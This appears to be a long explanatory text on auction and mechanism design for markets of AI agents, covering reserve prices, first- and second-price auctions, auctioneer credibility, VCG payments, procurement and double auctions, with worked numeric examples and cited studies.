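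An agent with value x has a *virtual value* of x − [1 − F(x)]/f(x). Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that the average revenue of a truthful auction equals the average virtual value of the winner, provided an agent with value zero gains nothing. A seller who wants revenue should therefore refuse to sell to an agent whose virtual value is negative. If the operator could use the hour for its own work, worth $3, it should refuse any agent whose virtual value is below $3, which raises the reserve to $6.50. An operator who cares only about welfare would set the reserve at $3.

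Agents in a second-price auction don't need to know the distribution of values, but a seller needs it to set the best reserve. The obvious source is past bids, which are excellent data when agents bid honestly. But if the seller uses A's $10 bid today to set a reserve of $9.50 for A tomorrow, A has a reason to bid less today. *An update on first price auctions for Google Ad Manager* (Bigler, 2019) describes website publishers doing something similar. Publishers often raised their minimum prices when they saw advertisers bidding much more than they paid. This raised publishers' revenue in the short term, but Bigler, a product director at Google, wrote that over time the practice could erode trust in the second-price auction.

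### Trusting the auctioneer's second bid

A seller can also lie about the second-highest bid, which is worse than adjusting tomorrow's reserve. If A bids $10 and B bids $6, the seller can tell A that the second bid was $9.90 and charge A that amount. A sees only its own bid and the price, so it can't detect the lie.

Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn (1990), in *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?*, argued that fear of such cheating was an important reason why second-price auctions were seldom used, despite their appeal in theory. They gave even more weight to bidders' reluctance to reveal their true values. A supplier who learns from A's bid that an hour is worth $10 to A can use that in their next negotiation.

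In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) retell a Connecticut auctioneer's confession. An elderly customer who trusted the firm had mailed in some high bids, and the auctioneer charged him his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was considerably lower.

Akbarpour and Li proved a theorem about this problem. They assume that the auctioneer talks privately with each bidder and will break the rules whenever doing so is profitable and no single bidder can detect it. A deviation goes undetected if, for each bidder, some set of honest bids from the others could have produced everything that bidder sees under the rules. An auction is *credible* if the auctioneer earns at least as much by following the rules as by any undetectable deviation.

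They then consider auctions that maximise revenue and in which only the winner pays, with independent private values from one distribution. No such auction is sealed-bid, truthful and credible at once, and each pair of these properties picks out one familiar format:

| Format, with the best reserve | Sealed-bid | Truthful | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
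| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

The conflict arises because a truthful auction has to base the winner's price on the other agents' bids. An auctioneer who has seen all the bids can misreport the losing ones to raise that price. The auctioneer cannot do this in a first-price auction, which is why Vickrey called that format "automatically self-policing".

An ascending auction raises the price until only one agent remains. It produces the same price as a second-price auction, but the auctioneer never learns the winner's value, so raising the price with fake bids risks losing the sale. Suppose agents A and B have values spread evenly between $0 and $10, and B drops out at $6. If the auctioneer pretends that B is still bidding and pushes A to $7, A quits one time in four, because A's value could be anywhere from $6 to $10. The auctioneer therefore averages $5.25 instead of a certain $6. Fake bids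 can be profitable at lower prices. For example, if B drops out at $4, pushing A to $5 brings in $4.17 on average. Starting the auction at the best reserve price, $5, removes this incentive.

The first-price rule loses some of this advantage when the seller's costs are private. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) proves that no sealed-bid auction is then both revenue-maximising and credible. The best reserve depends on a cost that only the seller knows, so the seller can manipulate the reserve and nobody can prove it. An operator that decides each hour whether to sell a GPU or use it for its own work has this kind of private cost.

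Publishing every bid would expose a false second price, but it would also reveal the losers' values, and the seller could still enter bids under invented names. Nakamura and Okamoto (2026), in *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility*, found that a seller cannot easily protect both the losers' privacy and the winner's price. A seller could keep low bids private by starting at a high price and lowering it until two agents have said they would pay. But the first yes reveals the winner's value before the price is settled, so the seller can charge more than the true second price without being caught. An ascending auction prevents this, but the seller learns each loser's value when that agent drops out.

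### Sealing the bids with cryptography

In Akbarpour and Li's model, bidders have no way to prove what anyone bid. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020) give them one in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*. A cryptographic commitment hides a bid until the bidder opens it and prevents the bidder from changing it in the meantime. In the first round, each agent sends a commitment to its bid, and the auctioneer forwards all the commitments to everyone. In the second round, the agents open their commitments, and the auctioneer forwards the bids. The auctioneer can't invent a bid of $9.90 after seeing the others, because every bid must be committed in the first round.

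The auctioneer can still plant false commitments in the first round and decide later which ones to open. Suppose it plants bids of $7, $8, $9 and $10. A then reveals $9.50 and B reveals $6. The auctioneer opens the $7, $8 and $9 bids, keeps the $10 bid closed, and charges A $9 instead of $6.

Ferreira and Weinberg stop this by fining anyone who commits to a bid and does not open it, and giving the fine to the winner. If no bidder can value the item above $10, a $10 fine is enough, because the sale can never bring in more than that. The auctioneer could still plant bids and open all of them, but it has to choose them before seeing any real bids. The planted bids then work only as an extra reserve price, which doesn't help an auctioneer who has already set the best reserve price.

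The hard case is a distribution of values with no upper limit, because an occasional enormous bid might justify paying many fines. Ferreira and Weinberg prove that a large enough fine exists if very high values are about as rare as in an exponential distribution, or rarer. With somewhat heavier tails, the auction is only approximately credible, and with the heaviest tails they consider, it can fail even with a single bidder.

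This does not contradict the trilemma, because the auction takes two rounds and relies on cryptography that the original model leaves out. It also requires each agent to put up money for a possible fine and stay online to open its bid, so an agent that crashes between the rounds pays the fine as if it had cheated.

Later papers have relaxed some of the limits. *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (2025) extends the method to some multi-item sales, including sales of identical machines with a limit of one per customer. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) credits Chitra and colleagues with a version that works on any public broadcast channel, without a blockchain.

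### Why the advertising exchanges changed their rule

The best-documented choice between the two rules is in online display advertising. When somebody opens a web page, an advertising exchange auctions its ad space among programs that bid for advertisers, and the sale has to finish within milliseconds. Most exchanges once used second-price auctions. Several had already switched to first-price auctions when Google announced in March 2019 that its Ad Manager would do the same. Cox (2019) wrote in *Simplifying programmatic* that the change was meant to reduce complexity and create a fair and transparent market. It did not affect auctions for ads on Google Search or YouTube.

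Part of the complexity came from running one auction inside another. Google's exchange first held a second-price auction among some of its buyers, then compared the resulting price with offers from elsewhere. Suppose A bids $5 in the first stage and its closest rival bids $2. A enters the second stage at $2 and loses to an outside offer of $3, although it would have paid $5. The ad space can therefore go to a buyer who offered less than A, even though each stage follows its own rule.

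Trust was another problem. Akbarpour and Li quote a trade newsletter's report that some companies were raising their minimum prices after the bids had come in. These auctions must finish too quickly for an ascending format, so under the trilemma the exchanges had to choose between a truthful auction and a credible one. They chose the credible one. Li later told AdExchanger, in *Auction Theory Ph.D.s Share Five Things*, that in a first-price auction "there aren't secret ways" for auctioneers to boost the price.

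That reassurance does not extend to an auctioneer with an interest in who wins. In April 2025 a US court found that a policy called "Last Look" had let Google's exchange see rival exchanges' bids before making its own, according to IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google* (2025). A bidder who knows that the best rival bid is $6 can win with $6.01. In its 2019 announcement, Google promised not to share any buyer's bid with another buyer before the auction. In September 2026 a judge ordered Google to retool its advertising system but did not break up the business, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026).

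*Why Do Competitive Markets Converge to First-Price Auctions?* (Paes Leme, Sivan and Teng, 2020) offers an explanation that does not depend on cheating. It assumes that a bidder uses the same bidding rule on every exchange, and so responds to the average of the exchanges' payment rules. An exchange that switches to first price then collects the winner's whole bid, while the other exchanges bear part of the revenue loss when bidders start to lower their bids.

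Suppose two bidders, with values spread evenly from $0 to $10, buy through two exchanges of equal size. If both exchanges use the second-price rule, each averages $3.33 per sale. If one switches to first-price, the winner pays its own bid half the time and the second bid the other half, and in equilibrium both bidders bid two-thirds of their values. The exchange that switched then averages $4.44 and the other $2.22. The second exchange therefore switches too, bidders lower their bids to half their values, and both exchanges average $3.33 again.

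Revenue equivalence keeps total revenue constant, so the exchanges compete only for shares of it. Reserve prices can change the total, which makes the proof much harder. Paes Leme and colleagues still show that if each exchange can choose a first-price or second-price auction and set any reserve, all of them use first price in any equilibrium where they do not randomise.

The explanation depends on bidders not adapting to each exchange. Paes Leme and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, say that large, sophisticated buyers do adapt, but that many smaller ones find it too costly. If every agent read each exchange's rule and bid accordingly, the exchange that switched would go back to $3.33 and gain nothing. The argument should weaken as software that adapts bids to each exchange gets cheaper.

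Bidders took time to adjust. *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (2021) used differences in publishers' switching dates and found that prices jumped considerably just after a switch, then tended to fall as bidders learned to shade. Bigler's *Rolling out first price auctions to Google Ad Manager partners* (2019) reports that in Google's own tests, the effect on publishers' total revenue was neutral to positive on average. Bichler and colleagues mention other exchanges that reported significant losses, but warn that changes in the economy and different switching dates make the effect on revenue hard to isolate.

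Most of Google's exchange traffic moved to first-price auctions on September 25, 2019, and Google reported in its December release notes that the remaining 3% or less had followed. Much of the buying software already had algorithms for shading bids, as AdExchanger reported in *Google Switches To First Price Auction*. Google also began telling buyers, after each auction, the lowest bid that would have won. With billions of auctions a day, a bidding program can use this data to learn how much to shade. An agent that rents a GPU cluster twice a year has too little data to do this, so it benefits much more from an auction in which bidding its true value is the best strategy.

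The table sets out which conditions favour each rule when a single resource is for sale.

| Condition | Rule favoured | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents know little about their rivals | Second-price | An honest bid needs no forecast |
| Agents differ in strength, and welfare matters most | Second-price | The highest value wins |
| A few agents maximise return on investment | Second-price | They shade heavily under first price |
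| Agents cannot verify the second-highest bid | First-price | The winner knows its own bid |
| Some agents gain when a rival pays more | First-price | A losing bid does not set the price |
| Agents bid the same way on competing exchanges | First-price | The exchange collects a larger share |
| The operator needs steady revenue | First-price | Revenue varies less from sale to sale |

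## Allocating several resources at once with the VCG mechanism

A second-price auction sells one resource, but many agents need several together. For example, an agent whose model needs the memory of two GPUs gets no value from one. Economists call resources *complements* when they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

### Why separate auctions fail

The simplest way to sell two GPUs is to hold two auctions, but this can create the *exposure problem*, which *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (2018) illustrates with radio licences. A bidder that wants to cover all of California and has no use for partial coverage can only bid licence by licence, so it may pay a significant price for a few licences that are worthless to it.

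Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues (2012) worked out in *The AND-OR game* how two agents bid when one needs both of two items, the other needs only one, no matter which, and each knows the other's values. The items are sold in separate, simultaneous first-price auctions. Suppose two GPUs are together worth $10 to the agent that needs both, and either one is worth $7.50 to the other agent.

No pair of predictable bids is stable. The agent that needs the pair can't afford to bid more than $10 in total, so at least one of its bids is $5 or less, and the rival outbids it on that GPU. The agent then pays for a GPU it cannot use, and would do better not to bid. But if it doesn't bid, the rival bids almost nothing, and the agent can profitably bid again.

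In equilibrium both therefore bid at random. With these values, the formulas of Hassidim and colleagues imply that the agent wins the pair 38% of the time and pays for one useless GPU 29% of the time. On average, its profits and losses cancel out. The two auctions achieve about 84% of the welfare of the efficient allocation, which gives the agent both GPUs.

The losses can be much greater with more resources. *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (2012) shows that equilibrium welfare with m complementary items can fall to on the order of 1/√m of the best possible, or around a tenth for 100 GPUs. It also proves that equilibrium welfare in separate first-price auctions is always at least half of the best possible if no agent values a set of items at more than the sum of its parts. Separate auctions are therefore a defensible choice for agents that don't need combinations.

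### The rule

The VCG mechanism lets agents bid on combinations. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (2026), which applies it to planning agents in a supply chain, sets it out in three steps. For an auction they are:

1. Each agent reports a value for every set of resources it might receive.
2. The operator finds the allocation with the highest total reported value, x*.
3. For each agent i, the operator works out the highest total the other agents could reach if i were absent, subtracts the total they get in x*, and charges i the difference.

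Let R₋ᵢ(x) be the total reported value of allocation x to everyone except agent i. The payment is then

pᵢ = [the highest R₋ᵢ(x) possible without i] − R₋ᵢ(x*).

With one resource, the VCG mechanism is the second-price auction. If the winner were absent, the second-highest bidder would get the resource, so the others' total reported value would equal the second-highest bid. With the winner present, that total is zero, so the winner pays the difference, which is the second-highest bid. Removing a loser would not change the others' total, so losers pay nothing.

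Reporting values takes more work under VCG than in separate auctions. An agent facing 20 different GPUs makes 20 bids in separate auctions, but under VCG it could report values for more than a million sets of GPUs. In practice, it may care about only a few of these sets.

### A worked example

Three agents bid for two GPUs, A and B. Agent 1 wants both together and values them at $10. Agent 2 wants only A and values it at $6, and agent 3 wants only B and values it at $7. All three report their values honestly.

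Giving both GPUs to agent 1 yields $10. Giving A to agent 2 and B to agent 3 yields $13, so the operator chooses the second allocation. The payments are as follows.

| Agent | Others' best total without it | Others' total in the chosen allocation | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $13 | $13 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $10 | $7 | $3 | $3 |
| 3 | $10 | $6 | $4 | $3 |

If agent 2 were absent, agent 1 would get both GPUs, for a total value of $10. With agent 2 present, agents 1 and 3 get $7 of value between them. Agent 2's presence costs them $3, so it pays $3. That is also the lowest bid with which it could have won, because its bid and agent 3's $7 bid for B must together match agent 1's $10.

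When the machines are identical and each extra one is worth no more to an agent than the last, the payment is simpler to work out. An agent that wins k machines pays the sum of the k highest losing bids made by other agents, as Ausubel and Milgrom explain in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*. In Mithril's auction, by contrast, all three winners paid the highest losing bid, $13, whoever had made it. Suppose one customer wanted two machines and had made both the winning $16 bid and the losing $13 bid. Its own losing bid would set its price, and it could save a dollar by withdrawing that bid. VCG would charge it $12, the highest losing bid from anyone else, so it would have no reason to ask for fewer machines than it wants.

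The other two winners still pay $13, so customers can pay different prices for identical machines, and the gap can be wide. Ausubel and Milgrom describe two bidders who each offer 12 for one of two identical items. One offers 13 for both items and the other offers 20. Each wins one item. The bidder who offered 13 for both pays 8, because the other would have gained 8 from a second item. The other bidder pays 1, because a second item would have added only 1 for its rival.

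### Why honest reporting is best

Agent i's gain is its true value for the chosen allocation minus its payment:

uᵢ = vᵢ(x*) + R₋ᵢ(x*) − [the highest R₋ᵢ(x) possible without i].

The last term depends only on what the others reported, so the agent's report matters only through its effect on x*. The agent does best when the operator chooses the allocation that maximises the agent's true value plus the others' reported values. The operator maximises this sum if the agent reports honestly, so no other report can give the agent a better outcome, whether or not the others are honest.

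In the example, agent 2 would still pay $3 if it reported $20 instead of $6. If it reported $2, agent 1 would win both GPUs and agent 2 would lose its $3 gain. Agent 1 could win by reporting $14, but it would then pay $13 for GPUs worth $10 to it.

When every agent reports honestly, the operator's chosen allocation is efficient because it maximizes reported welfare, which equals true welfare.

An honest agent's gain, uᵢ, also equals the best total welfare with the agent minus the best total without it. Agents 2 and 3 each gain $3 because welfare is $13 with both and would be $10 if either were absent. An honest agent cannot lose if it has no negative values and every allocation possible without it is still possible with it, because the operator could then choose the same allocation as without the agent and achieve at least the same total. If, in addition, the agent's absence would not take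 any choices away from the others, the operator never has to pay the agent.

### Groves payments and Clarke's version

The proof of truthfulness would work just as well with a different last term. The general form of the payment is

pᵢ = hᵢ − R₋ᵢ(x*),

where hᵢ can be any amount that does not depend on agent i's own report. These are *Groves payments*. With hᵢ set to zero, the operator in the example would pay agent 1 $13, agent 2 $7 and agent 3 $6. All three would have every reason to be honest, but the operator would have spent $26 to give away two GPUs worth $13.

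Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, studied firms, where paying people to cooperate is more usual. The head of a firm divides a scarce resource among divisions whose managers know more about their own operations. Each manager keeps the division's profit and also receives what the head expects the other divisions to earn, less a fixed charge. The manager therefore gains from anything that raises the firm's total profit, including telling the head the truth. Groves proved that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that each manager does best by being honest if the others are honest too. The auction proof above is stronger because it shows that honesty is best even if the others lie.

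The VCG auction sets hᵢ to the highest total value the other agents could get without agent i. Clarke (1971) introduced this choice in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* to stop people from understating how much they value a shared good. His scheme assigns each person a share of the cost in advance, and anyone whose report changes the decision pays an extra charge for the effect on the others.

Suppose three agents are deciding whether to buy a shared dataset for $9, at $3 each. It is worth $7, $4 and $1 to them, or $12 in total, so they should buy it. The second and third agents together value it at $5 but would pay $6, so they would not buy it if the first agent's value were ignored. The first agent's report therefore changes the decision and costs the others $1, so it pays that $1 on top of its $3 share, or $4 in total. Neither of the other reports changes the decision, so those agents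 pay $3 each.

The agent that values the dataset at $1 loses $2. This does not contradict the no-loss result, because the agent's value for the purchase is negative after subtracting its share of the cost. The three agents also pay $10 for a $9 dataset. Clarke noted that contributions could exceed the cost and that this might tempt participants into side deals. The operator can't refund the extra dollar to the agent that paid it, because that would cancel the charge that gives the agent a reason to report its value truthfully.

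This is not a problem in an ordinary auction, because the seller keeps the money. But when the bidders themselves supply the machines, VCG can pay out more than it collects, as Vickrey's trading agency would have done.

### Why an operator cannot pick another payment rule

An operator has little room to change these payments. In 1979, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont, and separately Bengt Holmström, proved that if agents may have a rich enough range of values, only Groves payments make an efficient auction truthful. Ausubel and Milgrom prove a version in which losers neither pay nor receive anything, which leaves the VCG payments as the only ones possible.

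The proof uses the envelope theorem, as the proof of revenue equivalence did. As an agent's values rise from zero, its gain grows at a rate that depends only on what it receives, which is determined by efficiency. Two efficient and truthful rules can therefore differ only in the agent's gain when its values are zero, and that gain is zero if losers pay nothing.

"Rich enough" means that an agent's values can change gradually in this way. Suppose one GPU is for sale, a rival bids $6, and everyone knows that the GPU is worth either nothing or $10 to the agent. The agent would report its value truthfully whether the winner's price was $6 or $8, because at a value of $10 it would still gain by winning. But if the GPU could also be worth $7 to the agent, an agent with that value would lose a dollar at the $8 price by reporting truthfully, so it would lie.

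*A characterization of efficient, bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms* (Williams, 1999) showed that efficient mechanisms in which honesty is only a Bayes-Nash equilibrium give agents the same average payoffs as Groves mechanisms. Ausubel and Milgrom extend revenue equivalence to several resources, so a seller can earn more on average than VCG only by giving up some efficiency or charging the losers.

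### What each step assumes

The proof treats vᵢ as fixed, which requires private values. If agent 2 would revise its $6 value after seeing agent 3's bid, its best report depends on what agent 3 knows, so honest reporting is no longer a dominant strategy.

Subtracting the payment from the value assumes quasi-linear utility, and a budget limit can break the result even when the agent could easily afford the price. Ausubel and Milgrom show this with spectrum licences worth around a billion dollars, and their figures can be scaled down to GPUs. Suppose an agent with $12 to spend values each of two identical GPUs at $10, and the pair at $20. A second agent values one GPU at $8. A third is willing to pay $11 for one GPU, or nothing if it finds a machine elsewhere. With honest bids, the first agent would pay $8 in both cases.

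But suppose the agent may not bid more than its $12 budget. It bids $12 for the pair and must choose a bid for a single GPU. If the third agent bids nothing, the budget-limited agent needs to bid less than $4 for a single GPU, or the operator will give it one and sell the other to the $8 bidder. If the third agent bids $11, the budget-limited agent needs to bid more than $8 to get a GPU at all. No bid is best in both cases, so it again has to guess what its rivals will bid.

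Honest reporting is guaranteed to lead to an agent's favourite allocation only if the operator finds an exact optimum. If the operator uses a shortcut that sometimes misses the best allocation, an agent may be able to steer it to a better one by lying. The need for an exact optimum makes large auctions hard to run. The operator can still impose extra rules, such as a cap on how many GPUs one agent may hold. Ausubel and Milgrom note that the proofs hold for any fixed set of permitted allocations, provided the operator finds the best one in the set.

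The last term in the formula is beyond agent i's control only if none of the other bids are its own. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026), which designs a VCG market for AI agents that run several tasks each, therefore calculates an agent's payment by removing the agent and all its tasks. Suppose one agent had made both the $6 bid for A and the $7 bid for B. Removing it entirely gives a payment of $10, which is what agent 1 loses. If the operator removed one task at a time, it would charge only $3 for A and $4 for B. The agent could then report $10 for each task and pay nothing. A principal that enters two agents under different names can do the same, unless the operator can tell who owns them.

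### Low revenue, and revenue that falls as bids rise

Agents 2 and 3 won by paying $7 in total, although agent 1 had offered $10 for the same GPUs. Each pays only the amount needed to beat agent 1 given the other's bid, so a higher bid from one lowers the other's payment. The seller therefore earns less when both agents value their GPUs more. The table shows what happens if both have the same value and agent 1 still offers $10 for the pair.

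| Value to agents 2 and 3, each | Who wins | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | Agent 1 | $6 |
| $4 | Agent 1 | $8 |
| $6 | Agents 2 and 3 | $8 |
| $8 | Agents 2 and 3 | $4 |
| $9 | Agents 2 and 3 | $2 |
| $10 | Agents 2 and 3 | $0 |

An additional bidder can have the same effect. When agents 2 and 3 bid $9 each, they pay $1 apiece. Without agent 3, agent 1 would have won both GPUs and paid $9, the value agent 2 lost by not getting one. Agent 3's arrival therefore reduces the seller's revenue from $9 to $2. Ausubel and Milgrom give the extreme case, an auction of two spectrum licences that earns nothing although one bidder offers $2 billion for the pair and two others each offer $2 billion for a single licence. They consider this weakness of the VCG mechanism "decisive to reject it for most practical applications".

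Ausubel and Milgrom judge revenue by the *core*, the set of outcomes in which no group of participants could do better by trading among themselves. In the original example, with values of $6 and $7, the VCG outcome is outside the core. If the seller sold both GPUs to agent 1 for $8, the seller would be $1 better off and agent 1 would be $2 better off. Only a revenue of $10 or more would rule out every such deal. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that whenever the VCG outcome is outside the core, the seller earns less than in any core outcome.

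VCG can also discourage useful mergers. Suppose agents 2 and 3 could merge and pool their data, raising the combined value of the GPUs from $13 to $15. They would pay $10 and gain $5 as one bidder, but they gain a total of $6 by bidding separately, so they don't merge and $2 of welfare is lost.

The problem arises because agent 1 needs a pair. Resources are *substitutes* for an agent if a higher price for one never makes it want less of another. Agent 1 breaks this condition because it has no use for A once B becomes too expensive. If it instead valued either GPU at $5 and both at $10, agents 2 and 3 would pay $5 each when they value their GPUs at $9 each, and agent 3's arrival would raise revenue from $5 to $10. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that if resources are substitutes for every agent, the outcome is always in the core and a new bidder never reduces revenue. If even one agent may have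 other preferences, some values for the other agents cause the problem. This limits VCG's usefulness, because agents that need combinations are the main reason to use it.

A related test is whether the sets of agents that the operator can serve together form a *matroid*. In a matroid, the operator can always extend a smaller set of winners by adding someone from a larger one. *Revenue Monotonicity Under Misspecified Bidders* (2020) proves that if the sets do not form a matroid, some additional bidder will lower VCG revenue. The example fails this test because agents 2 and 3 can win together, but neither can join agent 1. A sale of identical machines with a limit of one per customer passes it.

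Even when items are substitutes, the seller's revenue can fall when an existing bidder raises a bid. Hartline (2026), in *Revenue Non-monotonicity in Matching Markets*, gives an example in which each buyer wants at most one item. One buyer values item 1 at $2, another values it at $1, and neither wants item 2. The first buyer wins item 1 and pays $1. If the second buyer then raises its bid for item 2 to $2, each buyer gets its favourite item without competition, and revenue falls to zero. In a GPU market, this could happen when a software update makes an unpopular type of chip useful to one bidder.

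One remedy is to choose a core outcome directly. *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2001) proposes an auction in which agents raise their bids on packages of their own choosing. If they bid straightforwardly, the result is the core outcome with the lowest revenue for the seller. In the example, agents 2 and 3 would pay $10 in total, but each gains by leaving more of that total to the other. If agent 2 refuses to go above $4, agent 3 has to pay $6.

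Other designers give up exact truthfulness from the start. Because VCG maximizes only welfare, Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026), in *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design*, train neural networks to balance revenue, welfare and fairness when allocating resources such as airport slots and energy. Their auctions are approximately truthful, so an agent might still gain by misreporting its values.

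## Buying work from agents

Agents can also be the sellers. Somebody who wants a report written or code tested can ask several agents what they would charge and pay the winner. In this *procurement auction*, or reverse auction, each agent privately knows its cost, the least it would accept for the work. In the prompt market that Trivedi and colleagues studied, agents instead paid for the right to answer.

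The VCG rule carries over with the signs changed. The buyer picks the set of agents that can do the whole job at the lowest total reported cost, and pays each winner i

[the lowest total cost without i] − [the reported costs of the other winners].

For a single task, the winner is paid the second-lowest reported cost. If agent A reports a cost of $4 and agent B reports $7, A gets the task and is paid $7. A would be paid the same for any report below $7 and would lose the task if it reported more than $7. Its report therefore affects only whether it wins, so reporting its true cost is best for the same reason as in a second-price sale.

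An agent that sells work can win the auction with a low price and then deliver poor work, so the buyer must be able to check what it gets. A sale of GPU time does not have this problem, because the winning bidder bears the loss if it uses the time badly. An agent selling work must also judge its own cost and chance of success, which *MarketBench* (2026) treats as a precondition for meaningful bids.

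### Overpaying for a chain of tasks

Suppose a job has five steps, each of which a different agent can do at a cost of $1, and a rival would do the whole job for $10. VCG selects the five agents, whose costs total $5. Without any one of them, the buyer would have to hire the rival for $10. The other four agents cost $4, so each agent receives $10 − $4 = $6. The buyer pays $30 in total, which is six times what the work costs and three times what the rival would have accepted.

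Using the chain instead of the rival saves $5. VCG pays each of the five agents its own cost plus the whole saving, because the saving would vanish if that agent left. The buyer therefore pays $30, which is the agents' combined cost of $5 plus five times the saving. In general, if k agents have a combined cost of C and the best alternative costs R, the buyer pays C + k(R − C). A single agent doing all five steps at a cost of $5 would have received only $10. A buyer who values the finished job at $12 would lose $18 by buying it from the chain.

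If the buyer instead paid each agent what it asks, it would never pay more than $10, because above that the rival is cheaper. But the agents would have to guess one another's prices. If each asks for $1.90, they get the job and share $9.50, but if each asks for $2.50, their total is above $10, so the rival gets the job and the work costs twice as much as it should.

Competition at each step reduces the VCG bill without giving up truthfulness. If a second agent would do each step for $2, removing one winner raises the total cost only from $5 to $6. Each winner then receives $2 and the buyer pays $10. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) instead has language-model agents bid in a series of auctions as the work proceeds. In its experiments, imperfect competition was enough to keep the agents profitable.

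### When buyers and sellers both bid

On a platform that connects clients with agents, both sides have private information. Suppose a client values a task at $10 and an agent can do it for $4. VCG charges the client $4, the loss it causes the agent, and pays the agent $10, the benefit it brings the client. The platform must cover the $6 difference. The client and the agent each gain $6, which is all the welfare the trade creates, so the deficit always equals the whole gain from the trade.

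Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism can produce every worthwhile trade and no others without outside money, even in a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. The result applies when either side can walk away and the buyer's value and the seller's cost are drawn independently from continuous distributions whose ranges overlap, so that trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not.

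This follows from Williams's finding that efficient mechanisms give agents the same average payoffs as Groves mechanisms. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each spread evenly between $0 and $10. Under VCG, a buyer with a value of zero and a seller with a cost of $10 gain nothing, so the platform cannot charge an entry fee without driving them away. Every efficient mechanism therefore needs an average subsidy of at least $1.67 per pair of traders, the amount VCG needs.

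A fixed price can be truthful and efficient without a subsidy when the ranges of possible values and costs don't overlap. For example, if everybody knows that the task is worth at least $8 to the client and costs the agent at most $5, a price of $6 achieves this. If the value and cost can each be anywhere from $0 to $10, a fixed price of $5 still needs no subsidy, but it achieves only 75% of the possible gains, because the two sides agree only when the value is above $5 and the cost is below it.

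A self-financing mechanism can achieve at most 84% in this case, by allowing trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least $2.50. A simple *double auction* can achieve this. The buyer names a bid, the seller names an ask, and they trade at the midpoint if the bid is higher. In one equilibrium, the client with the $10 value bids $7.50, the agent with the $4 cost asks for $5.17, and the price is $6.33.

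Language-model agents may not find an equilibrium. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated classic double-auction experiments with language models in place of people. The models' markets approached equilibrium more slowly than human markets, or not at all, and allocated goods less efficiently.

### Measuring costs instead of asking for them

The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply if a platform can observe one side's private values or costs. *IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds a market on this assumption, matching clients' requests with agents that run language models. The paper calls the market a double auction, but it assumes that agents report their costs honestly and proves truthfulness only for clients.

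IEMAS predicts the quality, speed and cost of each agent's work on each request. It then matches requests to agents to maximize total value minus cost, within each agent's capacity. A client pays the agent's cost plus any loss its request causes other clients. In the $10 and $4 example, the client pays $4 and the agent receives $4, so there is no deficit. If the agent can take only one request and a second client values its own at $7, the first client pays $7, which is the agent's $4 cost plus the $3 gain the second client loses. The platform keeps the $3.

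The platform calculates each agent's cost by multiplying token counts (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) by the agent's price per token, instead of asking the agent to report its cost. An agent could still overstate its cost in two ways. It could set its prices too high, so that an agent whose true cost is $4 but whose prices come to $9 would be paid $9 if it was still matched. It could also inflate the token counts, which in the working system come from the usage statistics of the agent's own server.

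Those statistics may be false. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that charging by the token gives providers a financial incentive to misreport the token count. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) examines providers that generate several lines of reasoning for each question until a stopping rule is met, then bill for all of them. A provider can generate extra lines and reorder them so that each seems necessary. The resulting record can be statistically indistinguishable from an honest one, so even the most powerful audit cannot reliably catch it. The no-deficit guarantee therefore depends on how much access the platform has to the machines.

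The efficiency gains in the IEMAS tests came mostly from reusing text that servers had already processed. A server that handled the earlier turns of a conversation may still hold the processed text, in which case it can answer the next turn without rereading everything. On CoQA, a set of multi-turn conversations, IEMAS reused stored text 80% of the time, against 53% for the best of five other routing methods. The paper's headline cost reduction of 35% is relative to one particular method. Compared with the cheapest alternative, IEMAS cost 27% less on CoQA and 16% less on the reasoning questions of HotpotQA, but 3% more on QuAC, which tests long contexts.

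### Measuring quality

Other designs let providers bid their costs but require the quality of their answers to be measured. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that providers today charge for the computation a model uses while answering, so they profit from using more of it than the answer is worth.

In the example, a user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents, and providers add a 25% markup to their costs. The table shows the calculations for the leading provider's two options.

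| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Worth to the user | $1.40 | $1.80 |
| Provider's cost | $0.25 | $1.00 |
| Price | $0.31 | $1.25 |
| Provider's profit | $0.06 | $0.25 |
| User's gain | $1.09 | $0.55 |
| Welfare | $1.15 | $0.80 |

The only competitor offers the user a gain of at most 38 cents, so the leader keeps the customer either way and chooses high effort. That wastes 35 cents of welfare. In experiments with Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1-based models on mathematics, science and open-ended questions, Artola Velasco and colleagues found that the existing market loses up to 19% of welfare this way.

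One proposal is a reverse second-price auction in which each provider bids a price and an expected quality. The provider offering the user the most value wins, and the runner-up's offer determines the price. The proposal includes proofs that the outcome is efficient, that no provider makes a loss, and that the user gets at least the second-best value available.

Users will probably not get much of the improvement. In the example, the competitor could offer the user at most 50 cents of value by selling at cost. If the winner leaves the user exactly that much, it chooses low effort, charges 90 cents and earns 65 cents. Welfare rises from $0.80 to $1.15, but the user's gain falls from 55 to 50 cents. The platform also needs to know that the promised 70% is true, since a provider could otherwise win by promising 90%.

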